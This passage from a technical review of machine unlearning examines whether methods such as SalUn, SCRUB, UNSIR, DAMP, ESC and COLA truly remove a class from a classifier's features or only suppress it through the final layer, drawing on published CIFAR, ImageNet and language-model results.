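| SalUn | does the same, but changes only the parameters that matter most for the forget images | 95.54 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | moves the outputs away from the original model's on forget images and keeps them close on the rest | 95.66 | 0.00 |
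| UNSIR | trains on noise designed to damage recognition of the class, then repairs the network on retained images | 93.27 | 2.90 |
| SSD | shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the forget images than for other images, without training | 85.24 | 38.76 |

Hatami and colleagues claim that many existing methods depend on a lower bias to suppress the class, while the intermediate layers still represent it mostly as before. Their evidence is a plot of the final biases in a five-layer convolutional network after unlearning the cat class of CIFAR-10, where several methods left the cat bias negative. Elsewhere they make a weaker claim, that the lower bias explains part of the apparent forgetting.

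Zheng and colleagues make the milder claim that, because training on retained images pushes down the missing class's bias, unlearning methods may rely heavily on that bias, some more than others.

### How much the bias contributes

We can test both claims by converting the bias stability coefficients that Zheng and colleagues published back into bias gaps. The coefficient gives the size of the gap but not its direction, so we assume that the forget class has the lower bias. In the original network, the forget class's bias was 0.03 above the retained mean, so its total fall relative to that mean is the gap plus 0.03.

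| Method | Bias gap (logits) | Relative fall (logits) | Reduction in the odds of the forget class | Original probability above which the label can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.06 | 0.09 | 9% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.10 | 10% | 52% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.14 | 0.17 | 16% | 54% |
| SCRUB | 0.64 | 0.67 | 49% | 66% |

The last column is calculated from the bias change alone, assuming the change is the same relative to every rival class. If the class originally has probability $p$, its logit is at least $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ above any rival's, so a fall of 0.10 can change the label only if $p$ is below about 52%. At 99%, the lead is at least 4.6 logits, about seven times SCRUB's fall and about fifty times SalUn's.

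These bias changes are therefore far too small to explain why forget accuracy fell from 93.20% to zero, or to 8.10% with NegGrad+. Changes in the weights or the features must have caused most of the drop. SCRUB's bias change halves the odds, so it may have contributed on borderline images. The other three methods left a smaller gap than the 0.16 left by retraining from scratch.

As in ordinary training, the weights can do most of the lowering, which helps explain why the bias moves so little. If random labelling trains the network on a cat picture $x$ labelled "dog", with plain gradient descent and fixed features, the bias accounts for the following share of the reduction in the cat logit on another cat picture $x'$:

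$$\frac{1}{\phi(x)^\top \phi(x') + 1}$$

If the product of the two feature lists is 100, the bias accounts for about 1% of the reduction in the cat logit. When the logit has fallen by 10, the bias has fallen by only about 0.1, which is close in size to the gaps in the table.

The bias may have mattered more in Hatami and colleagues' experiment, because they used a different network and different training settings. Their small network has 128 features instead of 512. If individual features are about the same size in both networks, the product is a quarter as large and the bias accounts for nearly four times as much of the reduction.

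They also ran most of the training-based methods with the Adam optimizer, for ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam usually changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. Ten passes through 45,000 retained images in batches of 128 take about 3,500 steps, so the cat bias could fall by roughly 0.35 while the other biases rose by as much. Their version of fine-tuning replaces the head with a newly initialised one and uses a learning rate five times as high, so the cat bias could fall by about 1.8. These limits are rough, since the researchers adjusted the settings for some datasets and networks. Bias changes of this size could matter in that network, but the result doesn't apply to Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-18.

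An examiner can test the claim by restoring the forget class's old bias after unlearning and measuring forget accuracy again. If accuracy stays near zero, the lower bias wasn't necessary.

A method that Zheng and colleagues designed to prevent the bias from falling points the same way. It trains only the head and adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{c} \big[\max(0,\, b_{\min} - b_c)\big]^2$$

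The sum is over the forget classes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only when a bias drops below the chosen minimum $b_{\min}$. Forget accuracy was still zero in all six combinations of dataset and number of classes, and retained accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower than with retraining. The head's weights can therefore suppress a class without an unusually low bias.

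### Training only the head

The evidence for the head as a whole is much stronger. Gao and colleagues ran seven unlearning methods twice, once on the whole network and once on the classification head alone. Each cell in the table gives retained accuracy followed by forget accuracy, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class: whole network | CIFAR-10, one class: head only | CIFAR-100, ten classes: whole network | CIFAR-100, ten classes: head only |
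|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.26 / 47.67 | 93.20 / 0.00 | 74.53 / 64.96 | 73.51 / 0.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 / 0.00 | 93.08 / 0.00 | 70.80 / 0.28 | 66.85 / 0.00 |
| Random labelling | 92.93 / 0.00 | 93.39 / 0.00 | 72.19 / 0.00 | 74.09 / 2.32 |
| SalUn | 93.19 / 0.00 | 93.38 / 0.00 | 72.92 / 0.06 | 73.98 / 4.18 |
| SVD | 92.02 / 0.00 | 93.53 / 0.01 | 73.10 / 55.56 | 74.13 / 50.56 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 / 0.00 | 93.12 / 0.00 | 74.56 / 0.32 | 74.01 / 0.00 |
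| UNSIR | 91.84 / 0.48 | 94.48 / 0.00 | 73.58 / 14.58 | 74.27 / 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, training the head alone reduced forget accuracy to 0.01% or less with every method, and six of the seven methods had higher retained accuracy than when they trained the whole network. Head-only training matched full-network training less closely on CIFAR-100, where SalUn still classified 4% of the forgotten images correctly and NegGrad+ lost about four more points of retained accuracy. SVD failed to remove the ten classes with either approach.

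Whole-network fine-tuning left a forget accuracy of 47.67% in this experiment but zero in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so its effect evidently depends on the training settings. Zheng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the head alone. In all six of their settings, this gave higher retained accuracy than fine-tuning the whole network, and forget accuracy was the same or lower. When they removed one CIFAR-10 class, fine-tuning the head took 69 seconds, compared with 204 for the whole network.

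*Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that fine-tuning only the last linear layer is enough to manipulate existing measures of unlearning. It gives forget accuracy and membership inference as examples of measures that use only the final outputs.

These experiments show that changing the head is enough to get good scores, but not that a method with access to the whole network gets its scores that way. When Habbati and colleagues instead froze the head and the last block of the network, forget accuracy still fell to 4% or less. Changes to earlier layers can therefore produce the same outward result as changes to the head.

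The probe results suggest that the methods differ. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe could recognise the class almost as easily after SalUn or random labelling as before, as one would expect if these methods worked mainly through the last layer. After NegGrad+ and SCRUB, the probe did worse than on a retrained model, so those methods must have changed the features considerably too.

### Neural collapse and misaligned weights

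Gao and colleagues explain how a small change to the head can have such a large effect with a pattern called neural collapse. It appears when training continues until the network makes almost no errors on its training images, and it has four parts:

- The features of all training images in a class gather around the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all of them, have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible.
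- Each class's weight vector in the head points in the same direction as its class mean.
- The head makes the same predictions as the nearest-mean test.

With three classes, the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

To see what unlearning does to this pattern, Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the directions of a class's weight vector $w_k$ and its mean:

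$$\left\lVert \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert} - \frac{\mu_k - \mu_G}{\lVert \mu_k - \mu_G\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the class mean and $\mu_G$ is the average of all the class means. The distance is 0 when the two directions are the same and 2 when they are opposite. After one CIFAR-10 class was removed, the distance increased for that class but hardly changed for the retained classes. Gao and colleagues call this feature-classifier misalignment. The forgotten class's images still form a cluster, but the weights for that class no longer point towards it.

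They also prove what happens in an idealised case. Suppose neural collapse is complete, the head has no biases and the features stay fixed. If someone then unlearns class $c$ with the NegGrad objective, which combines gradient ascent on that class with ordinary training on the others, the head ends up with the weights

$$w'_c = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_c, \qquad w'_k \propto \alpha\,\mu_k + \beta\,\mu_c \quad \text{for } k \neq c$$

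where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1, and the means are measured from their common average. The forget class's weight vector now points directly away from its own images, and those of the other classes have turned slightly towards them.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and deer, all the class means have length 1, and each weight vector starts equal to its class mean. The table uses $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, with the second relation taken as an equality.

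| Image | Logits before (cat, dog, deer) | Logits after (cat, dog, deer) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.8, −0.15, −0.15 |
| dog | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.4, 0.75, −0.6 |

The network no longer predicts "cat" for the cat picture and still recognises the dog. But the cat logit for the dog picture has risen from −0.5 to 0.4, because a vector that points away from cats points partly towards the other classes. A bias edit would have lowered this logit. With ten classes the rise is smaller, from about −0.11 to 0.09 for the same $\gamma$.

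The general proof compares classes by the angle between their weights and the features rather than by their logits. The forget class's weight vector has a cosine of −1 with the features of its training images. This is the lowest possible value, so another class always has a higher cosine.

The proposition describes the best solution available to the head if the features don't move, so it isn't evidence that they stay still in practice. In a real network, the features can also cause misalignment by moving away from the weights, as must have happened when Habbati and colleagues froze the head.

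### A larger comparison on ImageNet

Most of these experiments remove a few classes from a small dataset. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They first scored how closely each method's accuracies matched those of the retrained model:

$$\mathrm{AGL} = \prod_{D} \big(1 - |A_u(D) - A_r(D)|\big)$$

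The product covers the training and test images of both the forget and retained classes. $A_u$ and $A_r$ are the accuracies of the unlearned and retrained models, so a perfect match scores 1.

The researchers then tested the features on other image collections, including Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in several styles. A nearest-neighbour classifier gave each test image the most common label among the five reference images with the most similar features. They also measured the CKA between the unlearned and retrained models on these images.

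The comparison included three methods not described so far. Pseudo-labelling gives each forget image the label of the retained class that the original model ranked highest, then trains the network on those labels. DUCK moves each forget image's features towards the nearest mean of another class. Contrastive unlearning trains the network to separate the features of forget images from those of retained images. All values except AGL are percentages.

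| Model | Forget accuracy (test) | Retained accuracy (test) | AGL | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, Office-Home | CKA with retrained model, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 76.5 | – | 80.3 | 89.8 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 75.6 | 1.00 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.5 | 0.96 | 79.8 | 90.7 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 76.9 | 0.94 | 80.3 | 91.6 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.2 | 73.3 | 0.92 | 75.8 | 85.6 |
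| SCRUB | 1.1 | 65.7 | 0.80 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.5 | 76.0 | 0.78 | 78.4 | 87.6 |
| SalUn | 9.3 | 19.1 | 0.15 | 38.5 | 9.7 |
| Random labelling | 5.5 | 13.0 | 0.12 | 44.0 | 6.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.3 | 0.12 | 29.7 | 8.3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that leading methods either badly degrade the features or only change the classifier. The bottom three rows show clear damage, since most of the accuracy on the retained classes is gone. Kim and colleagues suggest that loss functions without an upper limit make training unstable. This explanation fits gradient ascent, which keeps increasing the loss, but not random labelling or SalUn, which minimise an ordinary loss on wrong labels.

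In this comparison, all three trained only on forget images, so nothing in their training protected the retained classes. Pseudo-labelling also used only forget images but did little damage to those classes, probably because its replacement labels were already the original model's next-highest predictions.

The evidence that the better methods mainly change the last layer is less direct. Every unlearned model arranged images more like the original model than like the retrained one. Kim and colleagues also unlearned the last layer alone, and for most methods the features and AGL scores were similar to those from unlearning the whole network. They attribute this to shortcut learning, in which changing the last layer satisfies the loss more easily than reorganising the features. Pseudo-labelling gave almost the same results when they added Nesterov momentum, which speeds up training.

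But high similarity to the original model is weak evidence when the retrained model is similar to it too. In this experiment, the CKA between the original and retrained models was 88% on ImageNet, because a network learns much the same features from the remaining 900 classes. Kim and colleagues therefore made the test harder by removing the 100 ImageNet classes whose features were closest to those of the images in another dataset. When that dataset was CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the retrained model's nearest-neighbour accuracy on the birds was 23.9%, compared with 43.4% for the original.

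Judged by its outputs, pseudo-labelling looked almost perfect in this test, with a forget accuracy of 0.6% and a retained accuracy of 75.5%, against 74.3% for retraining. But its features still gave 37.3% accuracy on the birds, and DUCK's gave 33.6%, both much higher than the retrained model's. Pseudo-labelling had moved this accuracy about a third of the way from the original model's level to the retrained model's, and DUCK about half. Both methods therefore did more than "merely changing the classifier", although they left much of what the network had learned about birds in place.

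A low score can also be misleading. Contrastive unlearning's features scored only 13.7% on the birds, below the retrained model's score, but the unlearned model's accuracy on the retained ImageNet classes had fallen to 46.2%.

Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in two newer kinds of network, ConvNeXt and Swin. But even the retrained versions started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, as in Dolgova and colleagues' experiment.

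### Reversible unlearning in language models

Language models can also appear to forget while keeping most of what they learned. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent to make the language model Yi-6B unlearn 100 sets of texts in succession. At a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 16.8% on the forget texts and from 65.5% to 14.4% on the retained texts. Brief training on the forget texts restored these accuracies to 80.8% and 65.2%. At a learning rate ten times as high, both accuracies fell to zero, and the same training restored only about 2%. The model's internal activations had moved about 14 times as far from the original's as in the recoverable case. Xu and colleagues argue that small weight changes, particularly in the final layers, can greatly alter a model's output probabilities while leaving deeper representations intact. Their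 argument rests on a mathematical approximation, not a measurement of how much the last layer contributed. Training on the forget texts can also teach them afresh, so recovery on those texts alone doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge. The recovery on the retained texts is better evidence of suppression, because the brief training didn't include them. In one experiment that changed only selected weights, accuracy fell to 37.8% on the forget texts and 55.9% on the retained texts. Retraining raised accuracy on the forget texts only to 46.9%, but it used only retained texts, so it was a weaker test of whether the forgotten material could return.

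## What would it take to remove the class from the features?

An unlearning method can give every class an ordinary-looking bias and still leave the forget class in the features. Removing it requires changing what the feature extractor computes. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and they disagree about how much information about the class should remain.

### Repairing the bias

Zheng and colleagues propose two methods that suppress a class without leaving its bias unusually low. They say they want to reduce label leakage, so that someone who reads the biases can't tell which class the owner removed. Both methods keep the feature extractor frozen, which saves time and let the researchers study the head on its own.

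One method trains on the retained images and adds the penalty on low biases described in the previous section. While the forget class's bias $b_c$ is below the chosen minimum $b_{\min}$, the penalty pushes it up by $2\eta\lambda(b_{\min} - b_c)$ at each step, and the cross-entropy loss pushes it down by $\eta\bar{p}_c$. With plain gradient descent, the two balance at

$$b_c = b_{\min} - \frac{\bar{p}_c}{2\lambda}$$

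so the bias can settle slightly below the minimum. With $\lambda = 1$ and an average probability of 2% for the class, it settles 0.01 below.

The other method, bias gradient reversal, first trains the head briefly on the forget images with their correct labels. A picture of a cat would normally raise the cat bias by $\eta(1 - p_{\text{cat}})$, but the method reverses the sign of this gradient, so the bias falls by the same amount. The other biases and all the weights get their usual gradients. The method then trains the head on the retained images, without reversal, to restore accuracy.

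Zheng and colleagues also ran the two stages without the reversal to isolate its effect. The table gives the results, in percent, for removing one CIFAR-10 class. For both bias measures, a higher value means that the class's bias stands out less.

| Model | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy | BSC | MBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.53 | 93.20 | 97.09 | 51.08 |
| Retrained | 95.67 | 0.00 | 86.29 | 46.51 |
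| Two stages, no reversal | 95.96 | 0.00 | 86.39 | 46.39 |
| Two stages with reversal | 96.70 | 0.00 | 97.22 | 51.05 |
| Penalty on low biases | 95.89 | 0.00 | 97.01 | 49.68 |

The reversal reduced the bias gap from 0.16 to 0.03, about what it was in the original network. It had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the versions with and without reversal had the same retained and forget accuracies to two decimal places.

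Both methods score better than retraining on the bias measures. But like other head-only methods, they leave everything the features contain about the class intact. They remove only a clue to which class was forgotten, and the head's weights may still reveal that class.

### Projecting the class out of each layer

Hatami and colleagues' method, Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection (DAMP), edits layers inside the network without gradient-based training. It divides the network into five stages and makes the layer after each stage less sensitive to whatever distinguishes the forget class at that stage.

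For each stage, the method averages that layer's inputs over the images of each class. Let $\mu_f$ be the average for the forget class, and let the columns of the matrix $R$ be the averages for the retained classes. The method then subtracts the part of $\mu_f$ that a weighted sum of the retained averages can reproduce, and scales the remainder to length 1:

$$d = \mu_f - R R^{+} \mu_f, \qquad q = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

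Here $R^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, which gives the weighted sum closest to $\mu_f$. The direction $q$ is specific to the forget class, and the method reduces the next layer's response to it by changing that layer's weights $W$:

$$W' = W\,(I - \alpha\, q q^\top)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Zero changes nothing, and 1 removes the direction completely.

Suppose a layer has three inputs, with averages of (2, 0, 0) for dogs, (0, 2, 0) for deer and (1, 1, 3) for cats. Half the dog average plus half the deer average gives the (1, 1, 0) part of the cat average, which leaves (0, 0, 3), so $q$ is (0, 0, 1). A unit with weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) responds to the average cat with 1.9. An edit with $\alpha = 0.9$ changes the weights to (0.5, 0.2, 0.04), and the response falls to 0.82. The responses to the average dog and the average deer stay at 1.0 and 0.4.

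This holds in general, because $q$ is at right angles to the average feature vector of every retained class. But the feature vectors of some individual dog images do have a component along $q$. The edit changes the classifier's response to those images, so it can still make the classifier worse on the retained classes.

The strength depends on the stage. At stage $\ell$, the method trains a linear probe to separate forget images from retained ones and uses its accuracy $a_\ell$:

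$$\alpha_\ell = \max(0,\, 2a_\ell - 1)\cdot\frac{\ell}{5}$$

$\alpha$ is 0.08 at the first stage if the probe is right 70% of the time there, and 0.9 at the last stage if it is right 95% of the time. The method changes the early layers less because they detect edges and textures that all classes share. To remove several classes, it finds one direction for each class and projects out all of these directions.

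Hatami and colleagues tested DAMP on three networks and four datasets, removing either one class or several. Accuracy on the removed classes was zero in all 24 combinations, and in 22 of them accuracy on the remaining classes was at most 1.3 percentage points below the original model's. The other two used the small convolutional network on Tiny-ImageNet, where removing one class reduced accuracy on the remaining classes from 54.92% to 50.38%, and removing ten reduced it from 54.78% to 34.68%.

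These failures may occur because the network has fewer features than Tiny-ImageNet has classes. Its last stage produces 128 features, and 190 classes remain after ten are removed. The averages of 190 classes will usually span all 128 dimensions, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce the forget class's average exactly, leaving no class-specific direction. The method then either skips the edit to the head or, if rounding errors leave a tiny remainder, removes an arbitrary direction. This conjecture fits the other results. The same network did not have this problem on CIFAR-100, which has fewer than 128 classes, and ResNet-18, which has 512 features, did not have it on Tiny-ImageNet.

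In some runs, Hatami and colleagues increased the strength $\alpha$ by hand. For the vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, they added 3 to every $\alpha$. The edit multiplies the component along the direction by $1 - \alpha$, so a strength above 1 reverses the component instead of removing it. With $\alpha = 3.5$, the reversed component is 2.5 times as large as the original. This can make the network misclassify the class, but a probe may still use the reversed signal.

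### Selectivity

A method can make a class harder to find simply by damaging all the features. To detect this, Hatami and colleagues define a selectivity score for each layer:

$$\text{selectivity} = \big(\mathrm{AUC}^{o} - \mathrm{AUC}^{u}\big) - \big(\mathrm{ACC}^{o} - \mathrm{ACC}^{u}\big)$$

The letters $o$ and $u$ stand for the original and unlearned models. AUC measures how well a linear probe separates forget images from retained ones. It is the probability that the probe scores a random forget image higher than a random retained image, so guessing gives 50%. ACC is the accuracy of a probe that distinguishes the retained classes from one another.

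If unlearning lowers the AUC from 99% to 80% and the accuracy on retained classes from 90% to 88%, selectivity is 19 − 2 = 17 points. A bias edit scores zero at every layer because it leaves the features unchanged. A method that lowers both numbers by 30 points also scores zero, so the two drops are more informative than their difference.

Hatami and colleagues removed the cat and dog classes from the small network trained on CIFAR-10. DAMP had much higher selectivity than the seven other methods they compared, and its score was closer to that of retraining. Several of the other methods scored near zero or below.

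Selectivity is better evidence for DAMP than forget accuracy, because DAMP also edits the head, the layer after the last stage, where the depth factor $\ell/5$ reaches its maximum of 1. Gao and colleagues showed that changing the head alone can reduce forget accuracy to zero, so DAMP's forget accuracy does not show that its edits to earlier layers had any effect. Repeating the experiment without editing the head would isolate their effect.

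Another experiment removed nine CIFAR-10 classes one after another. With DAMP, accuracy on all the classes removed so far never exceeded 0.1%. With SalUn, accuracy on each newly removed class fell to zero, but by the ninth round accuracy across all the removed classes had risen to 78.1%. This would be unsurprising if the later rounds included images of the earlier classes, but Hatami and colleagues do not specify whether they did. Logit masking, which changes only the outputs, scored 0.0% throughout, so this test can't distinguish a change to the features from a change to the outputs.

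DAMP also assumes that a class's average represents it well. Suppose an input is +3 for half of the cats, −3 for the other half and zero for all other animals. The average for cats is zero too, so the method finds nothing to remove, even though the size of this input identifies cats perfectly. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest describing each class by several directions instead of one average.

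### Filtering the final features

Lee, Park and colleagues, in *ESC*, apply a projection at a single point, between the feature extractor and the head. Their method, Erasing Space Concept (ESC), needs only the forget images. It uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which those images' features are largest, and removes the first few:

$$\phi'(x) = (I - U_k U_k^\top)\,\phi(x)$$

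The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ removed directions. Unlike DAMP, ESC doesn't first subtract what the forget class shares with the retained classes, so it can remove directions that the model also uses to recognize those classes. A variant, ESC-T, reduces this damage by using a short training run to select only some elements of each direction for removal.

The table gives the results for one CIFAR-10 class and a small convolutional network, as percentages of test images classified correctly.

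| Model | Forget class, own head | Forget class, linear probe | Retained classes, own head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.90 | 86.40 | 86.57 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 44.40 | 86.02 |
| ESC | 10.73 | 8.23 | 85.59 |
| ESC-T | 0.00 | 25.07 | 86.08 |

The probe correctly classifies far fewer of the class's examples from the filtered features than from a retrained model's features. Accuracy on the retained classes can fall further on other data. On CIFAR-100, ESC reduced it from 79.70% to 74.21%.

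But the original feature extractor is still there in front of the filter, so anyone who has the model's parameters can delete the filter and recover the old features. As with Jung and colleagues' conversion matrix, the owner could also build the filter into the head by multiplying each class's weight vector by $I - U_k U_k^\top$, and get the same predictions.

ESC is therefore useful to a service that keeps its model private and sends customers only the filtered features. It doesn't remove the class from a published model.

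### Tying the head to the features

Gao and colleagues change the head so that it can't suppress a class by itself. Their class-mean classifier does not train the head's weights freely but sets each class's weights to the average of that class's features:

$$w_k = \mu_k$$

The approach combines existing unlearning methods with a class-mean head, which uses the average features of each class as that class's weights and updates the averages during training. With an ordinary head, an unlearning method can turn the cat weights away from the cat features. The weights of a class-mean head follow the features, so the network can stop predicting "cat" only if the features change.

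Suppose the head has no biases and all the class averages have the same length. The average cat's logit for class $k$ is then $\mu_k^\top \mu_{\text{cat}}$, which is largest when $k$ is "cat". The classifier therefore still recognises the average cat, unless another class has the same average. To lower forget accuracy, unlearning has to spread individual cats out until many of them are closer to another class's average than to their own.

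Removing the class from the features is much harder, and forget accuracy no longer falls to zero easily. The table compares the methods on one CIFAR-10 class, with an ordinary head and with a class-mean head. All values are percentages.

| Method | Forget accuracy, ordinary head | Forget accuracy, class-mean head | Linear probe after ordinary head | Linear probe after class-mean head | Retained accuracy, class-mean head |
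|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 80.70 | 92.49 | 85.71 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 78.07 | 92.57 | 84.68 | 94.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 54.50 | 67.09 | 68.02 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.78 | 74.79 | 60.68 | 92.51 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 12.91 | 85.29 | 31.16 | 91.79 |

With a class-mean head, random labelling and SalUn mostly fail to remove the class even from the network's own predictions, which is further evidence that they normally work by changing the head. UNSIR improves the most. A probe recognises only 31.16% of the class from its features, compared with 77.35% for a retrained model, and its accuracy on the retained classes is about two points below the original model's 93.98%.

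Gao and colleagues write that methods with a class-mean head consistently do better on the linear probe than retraining does, but in their results only UNSIR did so in all six combinations of dataset and number of classes. On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn still left more of the class in the features than retraining did. When 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes were removed, every method except UNSIR left more of them in the features than retraining did.

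UNSIR leaves a forget accuracy of 12.91%, which the owner can easily fix by also masking the class's logit. The mask stops the classifier from outputting the label, and the earlier training has already removed much of the class from the features.

### Collapsing the class into its neighbours

Jeon and colleagues use only retained images to change the features. Their method, Collapse and Align (COLA), first trains the feature extractor with a supervised contrastive loss, which compares the features of images with one another rather than with the head's weights. For an image $i$ with features $z_i$, the loss is

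$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}}$$

The set $P(i)$ contains the other images in the batch from the same class as image $i$, the sum over $a$ covers all images in the batch except $i$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when an image's features resemble those of its own class much more than those of other classes.

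Suppose a batch contains two dogs and a ship, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the first dog has a similarity of 0.5 to the second dog and 0.4 to the ship, its loss is 0.31. If training changes these similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.0003.

As training continues, the features of each retained class form a tighter cluster. The batches contain no cats, so the loss does not keep cat features separate, and Jeon and colleagues expect them to collapse into the clusters of other classes. They prefer this to deliberately scattering the cat features, which could damage the rest of the network. In the second phase, they replace the head with a new one and train the whole network on the retained images with the usual cross-entropy loss.

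On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, COLA took 4.9 minutes, compared with 155 for retraining. Its information difference index was 0.010, where 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original. Its test accuracy was 95.36%, compared with 95.64% for the retrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same retained images took 6.4 minutes and gave an index of 0.671. COLA's index was also close to 0 on CIFAR-100 (−0.038) and on ImageNet-1K with five classes removed (0.040).

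The comparison with fine-tuning suggests that the choice of loss matters. A trained network already labels nearly all its retained training images correctly and with high confidence, so the cross-entropy loss is small and provides little gradient to reorganise the features. The contrastive loss can still be large on the same images if their features are loosely clustered.

### Is the retrained model the right goal?

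COLA is designed to match retraining, while UNSIR with a class-mean head leaves much less of the class in the features than retraining does. Researchers disagree about whether it is better to match retraining or to remove more of the class.

Jeon and colleagues treat the retrained model as the target and call a negative index over-unlearning. Gao and colleagues count a lower probe score as an improvement as long as retained accuracy stays high. With an ordinary head, NegGrad+ has a lower probe score than the retrained model. Gao and colleagues give this as an example of doing better than retraining, but by Jeon and colleagues' reasoning it is over-unlearning.

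Lee and colleagues argue that the right standard for removal depends on the request. They accept the retrained model as the standard for membership privacy, which concerns whether someone can tell that certain images were in the training data. But they consider it the wrong standard when a user asks for knowledge to be removed. If the model can still combine what it learned from other data to recognise what it was meant to forget, the user sees no difference and has no reason to trust the removal.

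When the purpose is to delete data, the natural goal is to match a model retrained without it. Suppose someone asks a face recognition service to erase their photographs. A network retrained without those photographs may still produce features that help to identify the person, but it learned those features from other people's pictures, which the service may keep. Removing more would mean discarding what the network learned from those pictures. It could also reveal the request, because the network would be worse at distinguishing that person's face than one trained without their photographs.

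However, matching the retrained model's score does not prove deletion. Jeon and colleagues also tested a method that retrains the last ten layers from scratch and leaves the earlier ones frozen. The resulting model's index on CIFAR-10 was −0.349, so its features contained less information about the class than the retrained model's. But the frozen layers kept the parameters they had learned when images of that class were in the training data.

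When the purpose is to remove an ability, retraining may not go far enough. A company may want to prevent customers from using its model's features to recognise a particular person, or a class of objects that its policy now prohibits. Which images the ability came from doesn't matter for this purpose. If a probe still recognises 77% of the class, the removal has failed, even if the model was retrained perfectly, and UNSIR's 31% is a clear improvement. Cai and colleagues' requirement that no linear probe should recognise the class follows from the same purpose.

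But a low index can't be the only goal. Jeon and colleagues measured an index of −1.281 for an untrained network on CIFAR-10, far below that of any unlearned model, even though an untrained network is useless for every class. They warn that a low index may reflect a general loss of information, so anyone aiming for an index below the retrained model's also has to check what happened to the retained classes. Some loss may be unavoidable, because the features that help identify cats also help distinguish dogs from deer.

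The owner also can't stop someone with enough labelled pictures from training a classifier to recognise the forget class. Gao and colleagues' probe used 5,000 pictures of that class, and anyone with that many, plus pictures of other classes, could train a good classifier without the owner's features. The owner therefore has to estimate how many pictures a customer is likely to have, and test the features with a probe trained on that number.
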